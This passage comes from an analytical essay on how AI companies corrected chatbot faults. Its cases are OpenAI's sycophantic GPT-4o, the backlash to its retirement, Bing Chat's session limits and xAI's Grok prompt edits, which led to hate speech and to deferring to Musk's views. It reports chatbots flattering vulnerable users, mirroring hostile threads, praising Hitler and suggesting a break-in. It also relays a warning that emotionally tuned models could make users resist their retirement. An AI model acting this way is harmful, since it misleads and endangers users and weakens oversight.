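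It is harder to tell whether a bad score would stop a release, because companies rarely announce the products they have held back. GPT-5 passed OpenAI's review and then flattered the Princeton team's simulated user on almost every turn, so either the passing standard was low or the test did not resemble a long conversation with a troubled person. The Raines' lawyers argue something like the second explanation, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, the legal filings cite the GPT-5 system card as evidence that OpenAI's testing for these harms was badly inadequate. The new policy also did not keep every fault from users. In June 2025, a month after making the promise, OpenAI had to withdraw the o4-mini update, though this time its own monitoring detected the problem.

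OpenAI's alignment blog also describes using a model as a judge to find misaligned replies that no test anticipated. The judge's signals include users' objections and breaches of the Model Spec. In one example, the assistant repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and the judge flagged the replies partly because the user's mood had worsened. This is a better use of feedback than rewarding whatever people like, but a flattered user may not object. Brooks was enthusiastic for most of his three weeks, so only checking the replies against the Model Spec could have caught his case early.

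The second promise was an opt-in alpha phase, in which interested users would try a model and comment on it before launch. OpenAI promised this only "in some cases", which makes the promise almost impossible to break. Volunteers might also have been poor judges of sycophancy. The people in the April A/B test liked the model, and enthusiasts who sign up for early access could easily like it more. An alpha phase would help mainly if OpenAI asked testers what was wrong with the replies and read their answers.

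OpenAI's third promise was to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Willison welcomed this as the most significant part of the postmortem, because it looked as though users would finally get release notes. By early 2026 OpenAI was listing small changes to GPT-5.2, including its own mistake with the Extended thinking setting. But Abraham and Bucknall found that chat apps still did not disclose which dated version of a model they were using, so a researcher who finds a fault in ChatGPT cannot say exactly which model had it.

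### The written standard

OpenAI published a rule against sycophancy 13 days before it began releasing a model that broke it. Its first statement after the rollback linked to the rule, a section on avoiding sycophancy in the Model Spec of 11 April 2025, as a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki shows.

The standard existed before the correction, and users, journalists and OpenAI's own staff could all point to it. This helps to answer the worry that a process of correction might invent its own standard as it goes along. The standard had no effect on the launch because OpenAI had no test of whether the model met it.

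OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a user's instructions are usually the best guide to what they want. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed advice on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for situations that no instruction covers.

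The new wording could help with sycophancy or make it worse. A model that serves what people value, rather than just what pleases them in the moment, should tell someone when their business plan is bad. But Brooks kept asking ChatGPT to go on with the mathematics, and a model that took those requests as the best evidence of what he valued would have continued. Honesty and care would be reasons to stop, and the model would have to weigh them against his instructions. Testers will also find it harder to write questions that measure "care" than ones that check for undeserved praise.

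## What happens when users want the withdrawn behaviour back?

Developers rely on users to report faults, but users may also object to the fix. After Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session in February 2023, some testers said the company had "lobotomized" it. In *Microsoft Has "Lobotomized" Its Rebellious Bing AI*, Tangermann found that the chatbot now politely refused to continue after almost any request beyond simple fact-checking. Even "How are you?" could trigger the refusal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

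Some of these testers missed the chatbot's strange personality, but others had lost something useful. A software developer complained that the limits made it hard to work through complex coding problems, and another user found the new answers too short even after asking for detail. Microsoft could help these people without bringing back the threats. It loosened the limits in response to user feedback, as Endicott reported in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and stopped counting ordinary searches towards the daily total. By the end of March, users had 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

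The complaints had shown that the first repair was too blunt, but they couldn't show that longer chats were now safe.

### OpenAI removes GPT-4o and restores it

OpenAI had a harder problem with GPT-4o, because what many users loved about the model was closely tied to its fault. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and at least seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that the old models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and that conversations begun with GPT-4o then opened in GPT-5. The old models remained available only through the API. During the launch broadcast, an employee had GPT-5 write a "eulogy" for its predecessors, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*.

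TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) explains that OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify the choice of models for ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. OpenAI did not present the removal as a cure for sycophancy, but it worked partly as a correction because GPT-5 flattered people less. Shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had also admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

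Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's main forum on Reddit. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Another user told OpenAI's staff that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work and role-play, and that GPT-5 felt different enough to affect their ability to work.

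Altman gave way within a day. On 8 August he wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and OpenAI restored it on the 9th, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. By the 12th all paying users had it in their menu by default, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was surprised by how attached people were to GPT-4o and said OpenAI would try to give GPT-5 some of its warmth.

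OpenAI responded much faster than it had to Brooks, who had written to its support staff three times about severe psychological harm. Thousands of people were protesting publicly about losing the same thing on the same day. People harmed by a chatbot usually complain one at a time, if at all, so a company that responds to the loudest feedback will hear more from users who miss a model than from users it harmed.

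### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons: only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and the company had used the feedback from August to improve the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. The announcement did not mention sycophancy or the lawsuits over deaths.

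Even 0.1% of users may be a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated about 100,000 in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so the real number may have been several times higher. The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

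OpenAI had given 15 days' notice, but Platformer had argued in August that people deserved at least several months. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Individual subscribers got no extension, although they had known since August that the model might not last.

Small (2026) reported that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save it, and one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

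### What the protesters had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign, which formed after the first removal. About 27% showed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Some users had given the model names such as "Rui" or "Hugh". Lai also found that taking away people's choice was a key catalyst in turning individual grievances into a collective protest about users' rights.

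A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a slightly larger share discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Much of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had behaved, and a better model would not have removed it.

This gives some support to the constitutive claim, that alignment depends on the relationship between a system, its users and institutions. Even if GPT-5 were better than GPT-4o on every test, OpenAI could still have wronged people by switching them to it overnight. A defender of the property view can answer that the fault lay in the company's conduct, which is separate from whether its chatbot was aligned. That answer seems right, but it also means a developer can treat its users badly while improving its model.

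### Grief after an update

The best evidence on how such changes affect people comes from a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, which *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes. They compared ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 with an earlier change to Replika, an app that offers AI companions. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too, and some experienced the change as a romantic rejection.

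The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. They classified each post by tone, main emotion, and whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health. They compared posts from the 30 days before each update with posts from the 30 days after.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
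| Increase in percentage points | 25 | 13 |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Those who described it as an attachment partner were more likely to use language suggesting poor mental health and to want the old version back, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

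De Freitas's team also tested whether the reaction was ordinary disappointment, since people complain about most software updates. They asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, compared with losing a pet or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users expected to be about as disappointed by the other losses, but they expected to mourn the companion more than anything except the pet. The research included seven surveys with 1,452 participants in total, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026).

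These findings show that some people grieve, but not how many. Reddit users chose to join these forums and are probably more devoted than most customers, as De Freitas acknowledges. Part of the rise in negative posts may also have come from people who would have stayed silent if the update had not been unpopular. Words such as "depressed" in a post are not a diagnosis. The larger effect at Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships, but the two updates differed in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the cause.

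### Are these wishes evidence of what is good for users?

In bidirectional views of alignment, such as Shen and colleagues', people and AI systems adapt to each other. GPT-4o's users had adapted to it. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes how people with ChatGPT companions write instructions to preserve a companion's character when a new model changes it. If alignment were simply a good fit between the two sides, GPT-5 would have been less aligned with these people than GPT-4o, even though it flattered them less. Their attachment might be a sign that GPT-4o was good for them, but they had adapted to a faulty system, and the fault might have produced the attachment.

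One answer is to respect what users say they want. They know their own lives better than OpenAI does, and many preferred GPT-4o for reasons that had little to do with praise. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can bring a sense of security that makes people more resilient. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, said isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. There is also reason to distrust a company that overrules its customers for their own good, because it may save money by retiring an old model.

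The attachment also isn't worthless just because the chatbot caused it. People become attached to their friends partly because their friends are kind to them, and nobody thinks this makes friendship worthless.

The other answer is to discount preferences that the system itself created. OpenAI had trained its models partly on what users liked, so users' liking for GPT-4o is weak evidence that it helped them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem. The model would not need to intend this. If developers keep the versions that users defend most fiercely, they will tend to keep whatever makes users attached, whether or not it is good for those users.

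People can also misjudge how a chatbot affects them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely than the others and spent more time with people in person. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after they started using AI again. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who love a chatbot. But it suggests that people can choose to use a product every day without noticing how it harms them.

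Neither answer works for everyone who protested. A better test is whether a person would still want the old model if they understood what was wrong with it. A novelist might know that GPT-4o praises everything and still prefer the dialogue it writes, and we have little reason to discount that preference. For most of his three weeks, Brooks would probably have asked to keep ChatGPT as it was, but once he understood what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI could have applied something like this test by showing willing users unlabelled replies from both models, then asking them weeks later which advice had served them better.

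Users' grief at losing a behaviour deserves attention even when the behaviour should not be restored. A patient who depends on sleeping pills may suffer when a doctor stops them, which is a reason to reduce the dose gradually but not evidence that the pills were doing any good. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, made a similar point about GPT-4o, arguing that ChatGPT should be more careful with questions such as whether to leave a partner, but that someone who already relies on it for such advice may be hurt if that help disappears without warning.

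Companies have done little to soften these losses. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform had deliberately designed a way for relationships with its chatbots to end. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* summarises a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which linked poor support during the transition to worse immediate reactions of several kinds among users. But withdrawing a model gradually also leaves its faults in use for longer. For six months after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI kept selling access to it, though by the company's own account the model could miss signs of delusion.

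### What a choice of personality can settle

Both companies tried to satisfy users who wanted different things by offering them a choice. Microsoft gave Bing its three tones, and OpenAI now lets users pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. This works well for matters of taste, because someone who wants brief answers and someone who wants a chatty companion no longer have to share a single default.

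Letting users choose a style does not settle how honest the chatbot should be. A friendly style can deliver bad news gently, but it should still tell a user not to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI has to set that limit for every style. If warmer settings also make the model more agreeable, the people who most want agreement will choose them, including some whose beliefs are becoming dangerous. OpenAI would need to test each style separately for sycophancy, and its announcement included no results from such tests. Optional styles can also introduce new faults, as the "Nerdy" personality did in the goblin case.

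The menu also didn't satisfy the people who wanted GPT-4o itself. "Every model can say, 'I love you,'" one of them wrote, but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Some set up their own versions through the API, where OpenAI still offered the model. Protections built into the ChatGPT app, such as the router for people in acute distress, probably didn't cover them there.

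## How did a few lines of instructions make Grok post hate speech?

GPT-4o's flattery came largely from training, but the faults that made Grok notorious in 2025 came at least partly from text that staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had added to the model's prompt. Anyone on the social network X can tag @grok in a post and ask it a question, such as whether a claim is true. The bot answers in public, so thousands of people may see a bad reply, and any of them can prompt it for another.

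### February: an instruction to protect Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Within days, users shared screenshots in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, and the company patched that. Other users then asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and looked at its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

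Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. The company didn't say when the line was added, but the whole episode happened within about a week, so the line probably lasted a few days at most.

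Users could read the prompt and quickly caught the problem, so Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should". But one employee had been able to change the public Grok's instructions without a second person reviewing them, and three months later somebody did it again.

### May: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

The second edit came at about 3:15 am Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. For several hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes its answer to a user who wanted to check a baseball pitcher's pay. The answer discussed attacks on white farmers and a protest song, and never mentioned baseball. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers.

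X users again noticed first, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, and by the next day the bot seemed normal. xAI said nothing until late on Thursday, when it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person responsible or publish the text of the change. Grok's replies to users described instructions to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to work it into unrelated replies, but chatbots often invent such accounts.

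If the instruction was anything like that, it would explain the strange replies, because an instruction about one subject in the system prompt affects answers on every subject unless its wording limits when it applies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compares the episode with an experiment in which Anthropic made Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had to find and amplify the parts of the model that represented the bridge, while someone at xAI apparently got a similar effect by typing a few words.

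That same month, Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI blamed the unauthorised edit for this too. But the prompt that the company published after the scandal told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. That instruction might lead a model to doubt a well-documented fact even without the unauthorised edit.

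xAI promised to keep publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### July: sixteen hours

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an xAI update to code upstream of the @grok bot began adding eleven old instructions to the bot's prompt. The company called them "deprecated", a software term for something retired but not necessarily deleted. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's postmortem, lists all eleven. Several were harmless, such as instructions to reply in the language of the post and to admit when an answer was a guess. Others told Grok that it was "maximally based" (slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions) and should not defer blindly to mainstream authority.

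Users in Poland were the first to notice a change in Grok, at 8 am their time, according to 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*. The day before, Grok had answered questions about Polish politics neutrally, but now it insulted a politician in obscene terms. Staff at xAI didn't notice bad replies until it was morning in California.

At about 8 am there, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg and stolen photographs celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. When users tagged Grok, it responded to the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic meme, and explained the phrase when they asked. A user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." It then called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. Jewish Insider reports that it also wrote violent sexual scenes about an X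 user and suggested how to break into that person's house.

xAI switched off the bot at 3:13 pm, about seven hours after the Steinberg thread began and sixteen after the faulty update. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*, Turkey banned Grok for insulting its president, and Poland reported xAI to the European Commission for remarks about Polish politicians.

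### The three lines

xAI's engineers looked for the cause with ablations and other experiments on the added text. They concluded that three of the eleven instructions were responsible:

- Grok was to speak bluntly, without worrying about offending "politically correct" people.
- It was to work out a post's "tone, context and language" and mirror them in its reply.
- It was to answer "just like a human", make the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

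By xAI's account, much of the harm came from the second line, which told Grok to reflect the tone of the thread. Grok reads its instructions and then the thread before it answers. Normally the thread determines the subject of the reply, while the instructions and the model's training determine its tone. The second line lets the thread determine the tone as well. This produces a cheerful reply to a birthday message, but it also produces another joke about Jewish surnames in a thread of such jokes, because the line doesn't exclude any tones. xAI found that the bot gave more weight to matching earlier posts than to refusing an ugly request.

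The third line probably made this worse, because a bot that must be engaging and must not repeat the post has to add something. If the people in a thread are only hinting at a conspiracy, an obvious addition is to state it openly. The first line then removed a reason to hold back. This is an inference from the wording, since xAI did not publish the results for each line separately.

Bing Chat had also mirrored its users' tone, but Grok had been instructed to do so. Bing's chats were private, so a quarrel with one user stayed in that conversation, whereas Grok replied in public threads. The next user could tag it again, and it would then match the tone of its own earlier remarks too. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may also have found its own viral posts when it searched X for context, though outsiders don't know exactly how that search worked.

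Users also chose which replies to share. Grok was inconsistent that day, and would praise Hitler when baited and then call him a genocidal monster in a follow-up. Suppose each attempt to provoke it had only a 1% chance of producing something vile. If 300 people tried once each, the chance of at least one success would be 95%. The screenshot of that reply would spread, and the next 300 people could start from it. We can't tell from the screenshots how often Grok behaved this way, but a rare reply was enough to start the pile-on.

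### Which instructions, and which model?

People outside xAI first suspected a different set of lines. The company had edited Grok's published prompt around 6 July (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). The new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about this edit on the morning of 8 July, before coverage turned to the Hitler posts.

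xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that evening, according to TechYes, so its own staff may have suspected it too. The instructions it eventually blamed did not appear in the published edit. Because they came from code upstream of the bot, nobody reading GitHub could have seen them, and for three days outsiders had only the published text to examine. Publishing the prompt let people check what xAI meant the model to read, but on 7 July the model began reading something else.

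Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *No, Grok, No* that the sentence added to Grok's prompt would have caused nothing like MechaHitler in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He also quotes a tester who noticed that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings about X posts and search results.

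Grok's behavior after the repair supports the doubters. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that the new prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if they had "empirical evidence". Yet when trolls asked for MechaHitler back, the bot replied that xAI had fixed a bug, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). So the permission was probably not enough by itself to cause the hate speech. The evidence isn't conclusive, because xAI had also told the bot that it could ignore users' attempts to force a partisan answer.

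Another theory is that xAI had changed the model. According to Inside Telecom's *Is Grok a Good AI?*, Musk had complained that Grok's training data contained "far too much garbage". In June he asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train on, and the replies included a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. Experts consulted by The American Prospect (2025) thought he was almost certainly having Grok fine-tuned, changing its prompt, or both. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said a change in training was a more likely cause than the published line of instructions.

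Training might have done this by accident. Mowshowitz points to "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing code, starts behaving badly in others. An attempt to make Grok less left-wing could have gone wrong in a similar way.

A third possibility is that the bot was running a new model. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes one clue. Early in the episode, Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to have an odd habit of consulting Musk's opinions.

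xAI rejected all of this. Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, told members of Congress in August that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", and that it had involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

Musk gave more than one explanation. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that on 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". He later blamed a "system prompt regression". After Grok was back, he said that hours of work on the prompt had failed to solve the problem, which suggests that the problem lay in the underlying model. Private Eye's *Media News* quotes him as finding it "surprisingly hard" to avoid both MechaHitler and a chatbot too left-wing for his taste. These explanations can all be true. A model that had learned from ugly text could have been instructed to match the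 posts around it, and trolls could then have supplied those posts.

### What the ablations can settle

In the formula $B = f(M, S, C)$, xAI's ablations changed the scaffolding (S) but not the model (M). If the hate speech stopped when engineers removed the three lines, those lines were necessary for it, at least in that model and those threads. That is much better evidence of a cause than OpenAI published for GPT-4o. xAI also reported that the repaired bot passed when tested on the posts and threads that had triggered the hate speech. Microsoft never reported running such a test with Bing's worst conversations.

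The ablations don't show that the three lines would have made a different model post hate speech. A model with stronger training against hate speech might only have been rude when given the same instructions. To measure how much the model contributed, xAI would have to run the same prompt and threads through earlier versions of Grok and through other companies' models, and it has published no such comparison.

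In July, members of the House of Representatives had asked why people shouldn't conclude that the tendency was in Grok's training data and weights if it readily produced Nazi ideology when certain filters were off. Lim replied that the model had "remained unaffected throughout". That addresses whether xAI had changed the model that week, but not whether the model already had a tendency that a prompt could bring out.

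People who used Grok privately, in its own tab, reported that it behaved normally. This strongly supports xAI's view that the fault was in the public bot's instructions if the tab and the bot ran the same model, but supports it much less if the bot was secretly running an early Grok 4. Mowshowitz also describes earlier, milder replies, including one about "subversive" themes that Jewish executives had supposedly put into Hollywood films. If Grok wrote that before 11 pm on 7 July, the deprecated lines can't explain it, and the published edit or the model must have contributed.

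xAI says it tests each new model by itself and then tests the bot built on it, with experts trying to make it misbehave. Those tests apparently covered a bot with the intended instructions, and the code update then gave the public a different one. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked whether any tests before the May and July updates had shown signs of antisemitism. The answer would help to settle how much the model contributed, because such signs could not have come from instructions that xAI added by accident later.

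### Grok 4 looks itself up

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it had shut down the bot. Users soon found that the new model gave a strange answer when they asked for its surname. Grok has no surname, so it searched the web, where it found a viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler, and gave that as its name.

This happened without anyone repeating the mistake of 7 July. People had shared the old fault so widely that their posts misled the next model, Grok 4. Deleting the three lines from Grok's prompt could not prevent this, because the posts were on other people's pages. Bing Chat had likewise become hostile to a student after finding posts about itself.

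The second, subtler fault appeared when someone asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok looked up Musk's posts on the subject and used his position as a source. Several people reproduced this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Grok did the same when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked which mango is best. If users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources.

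Grok's prompt contained no instruction to obey Musk, though many people would have guessed that it did after February and May. It included an instruction to consult sources representing all sides. Willison's explanation was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's opinion when it needed one of its own. xAI gave nearly the same explanation. Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer quoted in SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025), said that earlier odd behaviour had come from prompt changes, but that this "seems baked into the core of Grok".

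By 13 July, the prompt included a developer's note that this was not the right policy for a truth-seeking AI and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". In the meantime, xAI added more instructions. One told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025). Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them. The update also seems to have removed the permission to be politically incorrect, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*.

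The lines were a sensible quick repair, but they didn't remove the tendency to look for an owner's opinion from the model's weights. A user who asks what Grok did on 8 July also has good reason to want news reports rather than the model's own account of itself, and the ban on searching steers Grok away from them. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the ban, presumably because users had got round it by telling Grok to search.

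## Who steered Grok's corrections, and did the fixes last?

In July 2025 xAI told Grok 4 not to base its answers on Elon Musk's stated beliefs, but Musk could still change those answers by complaining about them. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk wrote on X, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning", as Latin Times (2025) reported on 10 July. Grok's next answer to the question was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects, according to the radio station WUSF (2025).

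### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of how such fixes had changed Grok's politics. According to The Decoder, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They ran the questions with the system prompts xAI had used at different dates to recreate how Grok would have answered at each point.

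By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage that the statistics blog FlowingData quotes. The reporters also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have the public prompt, and its answers were much more neutral.

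Several changes followed soon after Musk had complained:

| Date in 2025 | What Musk or xAI did | How Grok's answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| June | Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for calling right-wing violence more deadly, and promised a fix | |
| 6 July | xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Grok now associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016 |
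| After 8 July | xAI updated Grok in response to its hate speech | Answers moved markedly to the left |
| 10 July | Musk promised to fix the "idiotic" answer about misinformation | Grok named low fertility instead |
| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | Answers moved right again, and Grok claimed there were two genders, after calling the number "potentially infinite" on 8 July |
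| 15 July | xAI brought back an earlier prompt that permitted "politically incorrect" answers | |

Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok moved left after the hate speech and that xAI reversed the shift within days.

The test resembles an ablation, since the reporters changed the prompt and observed how the answers changed. If they used the same model throughout, the differences must have come from the prompts or from chance. But the test can't detect changes that xAI made through training, and Grok 4 came out during the period the reporters examined. It also leaves out the threads that the public bot reads on X, and any instructions that xAI's other code added to the prompt. The results therefore show how the prompts affected answers to standard questions, and users of X may have seen different answers.

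The number of questions that moved each way is weak evidence of an overall shift. If "more than half" means 21 questions and "about a third" means 14, then 35 answers moved. If each had been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would have moved right about 16% of the time. The timing is more persuasive, because answers moved left after one update and right after the next, and on two questions they changed in the direction Musk had asked for.

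An answer can also move to the right without becoming less accurate. On political violence, Grok's June answer was about how deadly the attacks were, and its July answer was about how many there were. Both could be accurate, though most readers would draw opposite conclusions from them.

### Bias, or an owner's preferences?

Musk has a reasonable case for intervening. He owns the company, and somebody has to decide when an answer is biased. OpenAI's unelected staff also decide what ChatGPT should treat as neutral. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) notes that most major chatbots leaned left in studies cited by the Times. Researchers attribute this partly to training methods that encourage "kind and fair" responses. If most chatbots do lean left, Grok without its public prompt may look neutral only because it resembles ChatGPT and Gemini,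 and a push to the right could bring it closer to the middle.

But several of the fixes don't look like attempts to make Grok neutral. xAI describes Grok as committed to "political neutrality" and "maximally truth-seeking". A neutral chatbot could answer the question about Western civilisation by explaining that people disagree and giving several possible answers. The fix only replaced misinformation, an answer Musk disliked, with low fertility, an opinion he held. Multiple studies supported the claim about political violence that he objected to. Dupré reported for Futurism that Musk was also furious when Grok called The Atlantic and the BBC credible sources. After the edit of 6 July, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

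Someone correcting for bias would sometimes have to correct answers that favoured their own side. According to heise, Grok's answers as a whole moved left only once after May, just after it had praised Hitler. This suggests that Musk's preferences were the standard for the corrections. It doesn't prove bad faith, because he may sincerely believe that Grok's errors nearly all favour the left.

Grok 4 sometimes deferred to Musk even when nobody had edited its answer. When a news agency reporter asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it looked at the polls, then searched Musk's posts and found nothing about the race. It still objected that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision", SpaceDaily reported. But in most of the agency's tests, it did not cite Musk.

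Musk's correction loop was one of the fastest in these cases. He could object to an answer in the evening and see a different one the next day, while Brooks's complaints to OpenAI had achieved nothing. This is awkward for the process view, which makes it very important whose corrections count but does not settle the question.

Grok met two of Chai's three conditions for a correctable system and partly met the third. Musk could see its answers, and he noticed when they drifted from what he wanted. The edits often moved the answers in his direction, but about a third moved left instead. "It's not that easy to control," the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times. Even if Grok had met all three conditions by following every edit perfectly, it might have served only its owner.

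A defender of the process view could add a rule about whose feedback counts. For example, anyone could report a bad answer, but staff would change it only if it broke a standard the company had already published. Musk's complaint would then need evidence like any other report. xAI's promise of neutrality could serve as the standard, and both the old and new answers to the question about Western civilisation fell short of it. This rule seems sensible, but it gives the written standard priority over the process of correction, so the process alone no longer determines what counts as aligned.

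### Different answers for different users

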